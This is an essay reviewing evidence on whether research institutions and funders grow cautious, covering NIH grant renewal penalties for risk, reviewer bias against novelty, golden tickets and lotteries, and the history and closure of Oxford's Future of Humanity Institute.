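Hardly anyone has tested whether older universities or departments do less novel or disruptive research than younger ones, and there is no equivalent of the large studies of firm age and patents. Ordinary rankings can't settle the question, because old universities tend to be richer and can attract people who would do well anywhere. A better test would follow a group of universities that opened together, such as the seven founded in England in the 1960s, and compare how novel their work was at 10, 30 and 50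 years old with that of older universities in the same fields and years.

Researchers know more about disciplines than about universities. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans found that when researchers in a field publish a great many papers a year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and new papers rarely become famous. The field's size causes this, although fields usually grow as they age. A new university would have the same problem as soon as it hired people in a crowded field.

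The evidence on individual scientists is mixed. In biomedicine, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (2019) found that younger researchers were more likely to try new ideas. But Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, so most great work comes early in scientists' careers mainly because they publish more then. Tripodi and colleagues' finding about tenure also counts against a steady decline in boldness.

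Older scientists can affect other people's work too. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The scientists' collaborators published less in the same area, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This fits Downs's idea that long-serving people block those below them. But the blockage was in research fields spread over many universities, so a single university could lower the average age of its staff without removing it.

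Such blockages may have become more common at American universities after 1994, when federal law stopped them from forcing professors to retire at 70. Orley Ashenfelter and David Card (2002) found that retirements at 70 and 71 then fell sharply. A university founded in 1990 could therefore have an older staff today than one founded in 1890.

### Small institutes and major discoveries

The most relevant comparison of research organisations is by the historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth, though it is mainly about size and structure. In *Research Organizations and Major Discoveries in Twentieth-Century Science* (2002), he used case studies of about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States to investigate which had produced major discoveries in biomedical science. He counted a discovery as major if it won one of several important prizes, including the Nobel, or came close,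 for example by getting ten Nobel nominations in each of three years before 1940. In later papers he counted 291 such discoveries.

Only six organisations made large numbers of major discoveries: Cambridge, the Institut Pasteur, Caltech, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, the Johns Hopkins medical school and Rockefeller University. Rockefeller, though small, made the most. Hollingsworth also studied a control group of organisations with excellent reputations but few major discoveries. He found that three things hindered discovery: sharp divisions between departments, centralised control with standard rules, and so much variety that people in different fields couldn't talk to one another. All three were more pronounced in very large organisations, which rarely made breakthroughs.

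This is some of the best support for premise 2 in research, because it links standard rules and central decisions to fewer discoveries. It also complicates Weick's case for loose coupling, since departments that ignore one another can protect odd ideas, but Hollingsworth thought breakthroughs came when people from different fields talked often and intensely.

The six organisations give mixed evidence about age. Four of them began between 1887 and 1901, so they were young for part of the period. But Harvard dates from 1636, and Cambridge was almost 700 years old when the century started. Judging the effect of age would also require knowing how many young organisations discovered little, and a list of the most successful ones leaves those out.

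Prize committees may also overlook good work from obscure places. Hollingsworth replies that the scientists they overlooked usually worked in the same organisations as the winners, but he would have had more trouble finding overlooked discoveries elsewhere. When scientists moved during their work, he credited every organisation involved, which favours places that recruit people partway through a discovery. Because the researchers knew which organisations had succeeded, they may also have been more inclined to see good leadership there.

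The finding about size depends partly on what counts as one organisation. Hollingsworth counts Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences separately from its medical school, but counts Cambridge as a whole. If he had counted all of Harvard together, a very large organisation would have been among those with the most discoveries. If he had divided Cambridge into departments, he might have found that most of its discoveries came from a few of them.

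### Where the rules come from

Universities employ more administrators than they used to. In *The Fall of the Faculty* (2011), the political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg reported that American universities employed about 50% more academics in 2005 than in 1975, but 85% more administrators and 240% more other professional staff. In Britain, Alison Wolf and Andrew Jenkins (2021) found that the number of managers and non-academic professionals rose by about 60% between 2005–06 and 2017–18. The British figures have since become patchy because universities in England no longer have to report their non-academic staff numbers.

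These numbers don't show that anyone needs more approvals. Some of the new staff counsel students, raise money or run computer systems. Wolf and Jenkins also found that universities had cut clerical support while adding managers, so an academic may do more paperwork because the department secretary has gone.

Surveys of researchers' time give more direct evidence. In 2005, 2012 and 2018, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and federal agencies, surveyed scientists who led federally funded projects. The scientists estimated that, on average, 42%, 42% and 44% of their research time on those projects went on proposals, reports and other requirements. These are shares of the time spent on those projects, though people often quote them as shares of the whole working week. At the 2018 rate, a professor who spends half the week on such projects would spend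 22% of the week on these requirements.

The share of scientists' time spent on administration is high, but it barely rose in 13 years. The surveys can't prove that nothing changed, because they relied on people's own estimates and most of those invited didn't reply. But they give little support to the idea that the share grows every year.

Many of the requirements also come from outside the university. *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, set out 53 options for reducing the burden of federal rules, such as having agencies agree on common requirements and matching the strictness of a rule to the risk of the research. A university that opened tomorrow would face almost all the same federal rules as Harvard. If those rules have accumulated with age, it is because the government's system for funding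 and regulating research has aged, rather than the universities themselves.

Universities also add rules of their own. For years, many American universities promised the government that they would apply its ethics rules to all research on people, including research it didn't fund. The law didn't require this promise, and a number of universities later withdrew it. In Britain, Adam Tickell's government-commissioned review of research bureaucracy (2022) mostly concerned funders and government, but it also criticised universities' internal chains of approval and urged them to delegate more decisions.

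It can be hard to say who is responsible for a rule. After the suspension at Johns Hopkins, a university that demanded more checks than the law required did so by choice, but also in response to how the regulator punished mistakes. One test is whether the university would keep the rule if the government dropped its own. Few researchers have collected that evidence, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the 44% a bolder university could remove on its own.

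### New institutes that copy old ones

If age makes universities cautious, people could escape that caution by founding new institutes, unless the new institutes copied the old ones. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow more alike for three main reasons. Those who provide money or legal permission can demand similarity. Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that look successful. People with the same professional training also bring the same habits wherever they work.

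*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes one of their examples, the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on government money, and the Reagan administration had cut its funding. Consultants advised it to replace its many independent departments with a more centralised structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

Samuel Arbesman, who keeps a catalogue of new kinds of research organisation, asks in *Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?* (2026) why so many of them resemble university departments or start-ups. He argues that some become like departments because their staff worry about their next job. An unusual institute may close, and other employers will still want papers in well-known journals, so staff write those papers and the institute becomes more academic without anyone planning it. He attributes the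 resemblance to start-ups to investors who need the organisation to grow. Even a single sympathetic backer may lose patience. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Interval Research in the 1990s for open-ended work, but within a few years he asked for "less R and more D", and it closed in 2000.

If procedures come from age, a new institute should start with few and add more over decades, but if they come from imitation, it should have a promotion committee and a list of approved journals almost from the start. Arbesman's examples fit imitation better, though they come from his own observation and he doesn't count how many institutes conformed. The age of the field may still matter, because DiMaggio and Powell's theory says that organisations become more alike as their field develops. Harrison reports that DiMaggio and Powell now see this in academia, where young scholars worried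 about tenure write narrow papers for small audiences.

Rockefeller shows how an institute can avoid copying for a while. When it opened in 1901, most senior American professors thought leaving a permanent post to join it was too risky. According to Hollingsworth, its first director, Simon Flexner, instead hired a "motley group" that included many immigrants, several of them Jewish scientists, at a time of strong antisemitism. They had no ties to American universities or their disciplines, and the institute didn't divide its research by discipline. Arbesman similarly suggests hiring people who don't plan to return to academic jobs. Even so, Rockefeller began awarding doctorates in the 1950s and renamed itself a university in 1965.

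### New fields in old universities

Old universities have also made room for new kinds of research. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 in the Cambridge physics laboratory where Thomson had found the electron. Biology was an odd subject for a physics laboratory, but Crick belonged to a small unit there funded by the government's Medical Research Council. Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley housed AI safety research when few companies were interested in it.

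In several of these cases, outsiders supplied much of the money. The university provided offices, a respected name and employment contracts, so it risked little. A loosely coupled university can easily make such an offer because only one department has to agree. Keeping the space may be harder, since a growing group needs more from the university's shared administrative offices. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute for 19 years before closing it.

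We can't judge from these successes how open old universities are in general, because people remember the fields that some university accepted, and nobody has a list of the ideas that every university rejected.

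## Whether research funding penalises risk

Research funders rarely let outsiders see which proposals they rejected. Researchers who want to find out whether funders avoid risk have therefore mostly had to study funded projects or persuade a funder to open its files.

### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Its standard grant, the R01, supports a scientist's project for several years, and many university laboratories depend on these grants. When the grant ends, the scientist can apply to renew it, and a panel of other scientists scores the application.

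In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) followed 103,164 rounds of R01 funding from 1980 to 2015 to see which led to a renewal. Scientists don't agree on how to measure risk, so the study used four measures, all based on the papers each grant had already produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for differences between scientists, universities, panels and years.

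| Measure of risk | A grant counts as risky if | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most cited and least cited papers are far apart | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruptiveness | later papers cite its work but not the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | its topics are new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | nobody else with money from the same panel is studying its topics | 4.0 points lower |

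The NIH renewed 45% of the grants overall, so a ten-point difference is large. On most measures the penalty was bigger for scientists on their first R01. It seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, but there were too few of them to be sure.

These results are correlations. Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't see the renewal applications, so they had to assume that a grant that had funded risky research would continue to do so. They also couldn't tell whether a scientist without a renewal had applied for one. Most of these scientists probably had, since the share of grants in the study that were renewed in 2015 (35.9%) was close to the share of renewal applications the NIH approved that year (34.5%).

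A wide gap between a grant's best and worst papers might only mean that one of them was poor. But the gap also tends to widen with the number of papers, and the renewed grants had produced more papers than the others, which would make the penalty look smaller than it is.

Some scientists who pivoted had said in their original proposals that they would move into a new area, and the NIH had approved the plan. Their grants received about the same penalty as those of scientists who moved without saying so, which means the penalty wasn't just a reaction to broken promises.

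Risk is also different from novelty. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly easy to test, and Marshall did so partly by swallowing the bacteria himself. Novel grants in the NIH data were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky ones were less likely to be. But the study counted a combination of topics as novel if it had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years, so a grant that quickly followed a new fashion would count too.

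### Whether the penalty is too large

Premise 3 holds that organisations reject more risky work than serves their own goals. Lower renewal rates for risky work support this only if the NIH loses good research as a result, and it may not. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further scientists move from their previous work, the less influence their new papers have. A panel that marks down a change of direction could therefore be correctly predicting that the new work will have less influence.

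Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is excessive, partly because it is larger for new investigators. A funder knows little about what newcomers might achieve, so it has more to learn by letting them try something risky. But it also learns more from their failures. In the earlier example of Holmström's model, one failure lowered the estimated chance that an unknown manager was good from 50% to 30%. If her employers had already been 90% sure she was good, the same failure would have lowered their estimate only to 79%. Reviewers who reason correctly from results would therefore treat a newcomer's failure more harshly than an established researcher's, even if they didn't object to risk.

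They also argue that among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that risky grants had to meet a higher standard. But a higher average alone doesn't show this. Suppose a funder renews every grant worth at least 5 points to society. Safe grants are worth 4, 5 or 6 points, and risky ones 1, 5 or 12. The renewed safe grants will average 5.5 and the renewed risky ones 8.5, although the funder held both to the same standard. To show that the standards differ, one would have to compare the safe and risky grants that only just won renewal.

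If risky grants produce more useful work on average, it is odd for a public funder to renew fewer of them. The NIH has programmes for high-risk research, but they are small. In 2021 it made 106 awards through them, worth $329 million over five years, while spending $32 billion on outside research projects in that year alone.

### What reviewers do with new ideas

Reviewers can mark down new ideas even when they work alone and don't know who wrote the proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues showed this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They received 150 proposals for ideas about diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. They recruited 142 evaluators and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10.

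A professional librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an earlier paper. Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored much lower. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by about one point across the full range. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this difference must come from the evaluators' expertise. Experts probably notice more faults. Funders usually look for reviewers who know the subject well, so they may be choosing the harshest ones.

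The finding on novelty is less secure, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. It relies on 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, where Boudreau and colleagues knew enough about the applicants to adjust for their records. They couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, also found that faults count for more than merits. In an experiment with 605 experienced reviewers, they wrote mock comments on grant proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses mentioned. The risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did.

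Scientists sometimes prefer controversial projects. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different patterns of reviewers' scores. The researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. The choices were hypothetical, and scores don't identify specific faults that might worry people. Even so, the result suggests that some of the caution in research funding comes from how funders combine reviewers' opinions rather than from what scientists want.

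### What happens in the panel

For *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (2025), Kristin Oxley of the Research Council of Norway observed 75 grant panels at five funders over three years and interviewed 82 panellists. Individual panellists paid more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and discussion tended to strengthen this, as one would expect from group polarisation.

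Some funders' scoring guides made this worse by describing a top-scoring proposal as one without faults, which encouraged panellists to look for faults. When there was money for only a few applications, panellists saw their task as eliminating the rest. A funder of any age could quickly change its scoring guide, but a shortage of money is harder to fix.

Thomas Feliciani and colleagues compared individual reviewers' scores with panels' final decisions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, from 2012 to 2022. The comparison gives some indication of how many decisions panellists' arguments change, which observing panels cannot show. According to Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, a novel proposal was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to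 be funded than a conventional one with the same average score. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so novel proposals lost about one in twelve of the grants they would otherwise have received.

This is better evidence than most, because the researchers had access to the rejected proposals as well as the funded ones. It supports premise 2 for panels that have to reach a joint decision. The effect is modest, however. Applying to a funder with a success rate of 15% instead of 21% would reduce a scientist's chance of funding far more than proposing a novel idea would.

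Franzoni and Veugelers reviewed eight studies of American and European funders and concluded that most point to a penalty for novel or risky work. In a Swiss programme for ambitious collaborations, scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply but less likely to win funding. The European Research Council, which the European Union set up to fund frontier research, also favoured applicants with more conventional records.

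At the ERC, the penalty was larger for early-career applicants, but those at leading institutions didn't suffer it. Panels may tolerate unusual ideas from people they trust, or leading institutions may choose people whose unusual ideas are better.

Journals seem to welcome novelty. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. But journals mostly receive work that has already succeeded, because scientists seldom write up failed projects.

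### Why planned research looks worse than finished research

Gross and Bergstrom (2021) explain in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* why the same scientists might reject an idea when it is proposed but admire it once it is a finished paper. They assume that people value research for changing beliefs.

Suppose 70% of the scientists in a field are almost certain that there is no life on Mars, the other 30% are almost certain that there is, and an experiment could settle the question. Scientists who were wrong would value the result at 1, and those who were right would value it at 0 because they would learn nothing.

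Suppose 70% of scientists in a field are sure that Mars is lifeless and the other 30% are sure that it has life. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects an experiment to change the minds of the 70% who don't, so she values it at 0.7. If she could run it before submitting the result to a journal, she would expect an enthusiastic response. But if she needs a grant, reviewers will judge the plan by their own beliefs. Those who are sure that Mars is lifeless expect the result to surprise only 30% of the field, so they value the experiment at 0.3. The average across all reviewers is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If reviewers consider only what they themselves would learn, they value the experiment at zero, because each is already sure of the answer.

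A scientist with an unpopular hunch can therefore benefit from it only after doing the work. Funders that judge plans will prefer questions on which reviewers are unsure, even if the reviewers are willing to take risks. The model doesn't show that this is bad for science, since most unpopular hunches may well be wrong.

### Why scientists choose safe projects

Scientists might choose safe work even if funders accepted every proposal. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) traces this to how scientists are rewarded. Other scientists decide who gets jobs and prestige, and they can see a project's results but not how risky it was or how hard someone worked on it. They therefore can't tell whether a scientist with no results took a risk that failed or was lazy.

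If the scientific community rewarded failures as well as successes, scientists would have no reason to work hard. It therefore rewards publication, which makes risky projects less attractive. It could offset this with enormous rewards for great discoveries, but many hard-working scientists would then end up with very little through bad luck. Because scientists set one another's rewards, they settle for a system that protects their livelihoods and leads to less risky research.

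In the paper's numerical example, a project with a probability *r* of failing is worth *r* on average if it succeeds. A hard-working scientist's expected output is then *r*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *r* is one half. If everyone could observe effort, the community would tell scientists to take that much risk and reward them all equally whatever happened. When nobody can observe effort, scientists take less risk and work less hard under the reward system that suits them best, and output falls to 0.203, about 19% less.

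In this model, the caution makes sense by the scientists' own standards, but the public gets less for its money. Whether that supports premise 3 depends on whose goals count. The problem should be smaller in fields such as particle physics and space exploration, where huge teams make it obvious who is working.

The model is simple, in that each scientist does one project and all are equally able. But there is some evidence that researchers do respond to these incentives. Narrowly missing an ERC grant led early-career scientists who could apply again to do less novel work, presumably because they wanted a safer application next time. In a survey by Fast Grants, which funded research during the Covid pandemic, 78% of the scientists said they would change their research substantially if funders didn't constrain them.

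Researchers can also learn caution from their supervisors. Sotaro Shibayama and colleagues found that doctoral students pick up their supervisors' attitude to risk and still have it ten years later, even after changing universities and topics. If so, a new institute that recruits from cautious laboratories will start out cautious.

### Whether funders have become more cautious

None of these penalties shows that funders grow cautious with age. Testing that requires following the same funder over time, which researchers have done mainly for the NIH, with mixed results.

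Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk stayed roughly the same from 1980 to 2015, while the NIH aged. Competition for its grants became much tougher over the period. In Oxley's panels, a shortage of money made people look harder for faults, so tougher competition could have raised the penalty even if age had no effect. But the NIH also changed its policies, which could have offset a rise.

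Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (2020) found that, over several decades, the NIH became less likely to support work that built on the newest ideas and came to favour ideas that were seven to ten years old. This is compatible with the stable penalty for risk, because an idea can be recent without being risky. The shift is consistent with premise 1, but it could also be explained by tougher competition or by the rising age of NIH-funded scientists, since younger biomedical researchers are more likely to try new ideas.

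The ERC is a better test because it began only in 2007, with the stated aim of funding high-risk, high-gain research. Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan found the penalty for applicants with novel research records in its competitions from 2007 to 2013. Rules that build up over decades can't explain caution in a funder less than seven years old. Its panellists may have brought their habits from older funders, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect.

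The ERC has since changed its mission statement and now promises to support excellent research in general. The change looks like a drift towards caution, but it is weak evidence that panels changed their decisions.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

The best-known evidence that science has become more conservative is about whole fields rather than funders. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), and found that the average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field.

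Their index scores a paper by what later papers cite. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the original but none of the work the original built on, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the earlier work. The average is the original paper's disruptiveness. The idea is that a discovery such as the structure of DNA makes earlier work on the subject unnecessary, so people stop citing it.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that the decline came from errors in the data. If the database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't be counted as citing the work it built on, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these papers did have references, but the database had missed them. Such errors were more common for older papers, and a plotting mistake had left the papers with no recorded references out of the original charts.

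A small share of papers with missing references can greatly change average disruptiveness. Suppose ordinary papers always average 0.02 and papers with missing references score 1. If 10% of papers in an early year have missing references, the average for that year is 0.118. If only 1% do in a later year, the average is about 0.030. Measured disruptiveness has fallen by about three-quarters, even though the average for ordinary papers hasn't changed.

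Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a smaller but still meaningful decline remains after removing papers without references, and that their critics had used a database with even more of these errors. The original figure of over 90% therefore shouldn't be relied on, but it is too early to say there was no decline.

The same errors could affect one of the four measures in the NIH study, the score each grant received for its most disruptive paper. Grants with the highest scores were renewed more often than those just below them. Missing references might explain this, since they would give some ordinary grants a top score.

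Even a real decline would be weak evidence about ageing institutions. Modern papers have longer reference lists, so they are more likely to cite both a discovery and the work behind it. Chu and Evans found that large fields concentrate on famous papers, which could also produce a decline even if every university and funder were new.

### Longer grants and freer managers

If short-term results are a poor guide to effort, a funder can wait longer before judging, which makes it easier to tell bad luck from idleness. If each of a hard-working scientist's projects has an even chance of failing, a single project will fail half the time, but five in a row will all fail only about 3% of the time.

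The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American charity, funds people rather than projects. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones who relied on NIH grants. Hughes appointments lasted five years in the period they studied, with a lenient first review, and now last seven. The Hughes scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations, but more flops as well. They were also more likely to move into new topics.

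This is the strongest result in favour of any of the reforms, but the institute chooses its scientists very carefully and may have picked people who were about to do great work anyway. It is also unclear how much of the result came from the longer grants and how much from other features, such as not requiring preliminary results.

Later evidence is less encouraging. ERC grants also go to individuals and usually last five years. Veugelers and colleagues found that winning one didn't make senior scientists' work more novel. Early-career winners did more novel work than unsuccessful applicants, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants had moved to safer topics. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham (2023) asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants. Longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks, and only slightly.

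Another approach is to let one official decide. At ARPA-E, an American energy technology agency, programme directors read reviewers' opinions but make their own choices. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors tended to favour proposals that divided reviewers, and that this did no clear harm to the projects' short-term performance. Nobody yet knows whether this preference led to more breakthroughs.

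Officials don't always use the freedom to fund research without outside review. From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most areas of American science outside medicine, let its staff make small exploratory grants this way. An evaluation found that the programme produced some transformative research, but staff spent only a small part of the money available to them. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, blames a culture in which staff treat peer review as an unquestionable part of science. Staff may also have feared for their careers, since an official who funds a failure alone has no panel to share the blame.

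### One reviewer's vote

Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket", which can win funding for one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation, another private Danish funder, has done this since 2017 in a programme for unusual ideas. Three panel members rate each anonymous application, and each member has one golden ticket per round. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. Aarhus University reports that 52 of 319 applications won funding in a recent round. The panel had 21 members, so golden tickets could have decided up to 40% of those grants, though some of the applications would have won anyway.

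In one set of Swiss applications, 22% of the rejected proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line. A golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer get a proposal funded despite the others' votes, could have rescued some of these proposals, but it is hard to know whether the reviewers who favoured them were right.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Many later appeared elsewhere, so Wang could count their citations. Wang compared several ways the conference could have chosen the extra papers if it had accepted 10% more each year.

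Choosing the papers with the highest average reviewer scores worked best, and those papers ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn at random. After allowing for the average score, choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a random draw, which suggests that a lone enthusiast's opinion is mostly noise.

But the test may not capture the benefit that golden tickets are meant to provide, because a percentile can't exceed 100 and a paper that transforms its field therefore scores hardly better than a very good one. As with Malenko and colleagues' venture capitalists, the case for following one enthusiast depends on rare successes that are worth far more than the rest. Wang also had no record of real golden tickets, and a reviewer with only one to use would probably think harder about it than about an ordinary high score. Wang could find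 no citation record for about three in ten of the rejected papers.

### Lotteries

Chance plays a large part in research funding. Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) used the variation in reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian applications to estimate how funding decisions would have changed with different reviewers. By their estimate, 59% of the 620 funded applications would sometimes have been rejected, and only 9% of all applications would always have been funded.

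Exactly where a funder sets its cutoff may not matter much either. When a US stimulus law gave the NIH's heart institute extra money, the institute funded 165 grants it would normally have rejected. Their citations per dollar didn't clearly differ from those of 458 grants that had qualified in the usual way.

If reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the funding cutoff, drawing lots among them would be cheaper and no less accurate. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots in one of its schemes after reviewers have removed the weaker proposals, and applicants support the lottery by about two to one. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy use draws for some close decisions.

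A lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff might stop panels from using small faults to break ties, but it can't help a proposal the panel has already rejected as too risky. A lottery among all applications could, but it would ignore what reviewers know. In Wang's data, even among rejected papers, those with better average scores went on to do better. Feliciani and colleagues' simulations suggest that golden tickets would help novel proposals, while lotteries would help them only in some cases.

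### What a proper trial would need

Franzoni and Veugelers report that many funders have adopted or announced reforms like these but that few have measured the effects. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, Azoulay proposed four randomised trials of changes to NIH review. The NSF's budget request for 2027 includes trials of golden tickets.

Such trials need to be large because breakthroughs are rare. Suppose 2% of ordinary grants lead to a breakthrough, and a new way of choosing grants would double that to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a funder would need about 1,140 grants in each group. At 52 grants a round, Villum would need 44 rounds. The NIH makes roughly 7,500 R01 awards a year, so it could start a trial of that size in one year, though it might then have to wait a decade or more to find out which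 grants had led to breakthroughs.

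## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Nobody has run such a trial on whole universities, so people who think universities are too cautious usually argue from individual cases. In AI safety, a favourite case is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Oxford opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford has said very little about the closure, so nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from people who worked at FHI.

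### From four people to forty

In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it went to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wanted to study the biggest questions about humanity's future (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). One was whether humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential, a danger known as existential risk. The grant covered three years, and the new Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy.

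Bostrom started with three salaried researchers. Sandberg, one of them, recalls that they had to write papers other academics would recognise, and that some of their work mainly paid the bills. FHI later studied risk in the insurance industry, for example, because the reinsurer Amlin was paying part of its costs. But its researchers also developed more unusual ideas, such as the unilateralist's curse.

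In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller and attracted donors' attention. By Sandberg's figures, Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors had given FHI about £4.4 million by 2016. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy made a single grant of £13.3 million, the largest donation in the faculty's history, and let FHI decide how to use it. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff and, according to Ough, had outgrown the faculty that housed it.

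FHI then shrank almost as fast as it had grown. Late in 2020 it had to stop hiring and raising money. Sandberg says the faculty imposed this freeze, while Ough says the university did. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions, but it left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent, and by June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer.

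### The 308 emails and the missing forecasts

FHI's staff complained most about delay. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into an account that FHI could use. An administrator jokingly defined a unit, the "Oxford," as the work of reading and writing 308 emails.

At five minutes each, the 308 emails would take about 26 hours. At £30 an hour, that would cost £770, which is nearly 8% of a £10,000 grant but less than 0.01% of a £13.3 million one. Such paperwork therefore discourages small grants most, and researchers often use small grants to find out whether an odd idea is worth pursuing. FHI did get the money, so the emails are evidence of waste, but not of a good project being turned down.

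A dropped forecasting project is better evidence. Early in the Covid pandemic, FHI researchers set up a project that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have warned of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and getting the grant through the university proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened.

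This episode is the closest FHI's history comes to a documented false rejection. Epidemic forecasts lose their value within weeks, so a late approval would have been little better than a refusal. However, only Kulveit and his colleagues have described the episode, and nobody can know how good the forecasts would have been. The university also had some reason to check contracts with outsiders carefully, since it is responsible if something goes wrong.

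Hiring may have mattered more in the long run. Sandberg reports that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic career. It could still take chances on junior researchers by hiring them on contracts of two or three years. The university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI let these contracts expire when people didn't fit, and it offered extensions to only about 30% of those it hired.

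Short contracts put off established academics, who would have had to give up a permanent post. They also made FHI easy to close, because the faculty only had to let the contracts run out.

### FHI's own part in the quarrel

The university had complaints too, most of them small. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill.

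Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty on FHI's behalf for four years, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that FHI had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and several people at FHI helped found it.) He thought that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the closure, but that Oxford had also behaved very badly at times.

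Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom and the staff, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs of trouble. She also thought a good part of FHI's research was low quality.

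Sandberg concedes much of this, including that FHI didn't put enough effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He also thinks that it kept its informal structure for too long and handled the change badly. Bostrom and his first three researchers formed six pairs of colleagues, while 40 people form 780, so the habits of 2006 were unlikely to still work in 2019.

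Another commenter on the forum defended Bostrom, arguing that universities constantly press such institutes to become conventional and that FHI kept producing important ideas because Bostrom refused to give in. On this view, 19 good years were a success, and a more obedient FHI might have lasted longer but achieved less.

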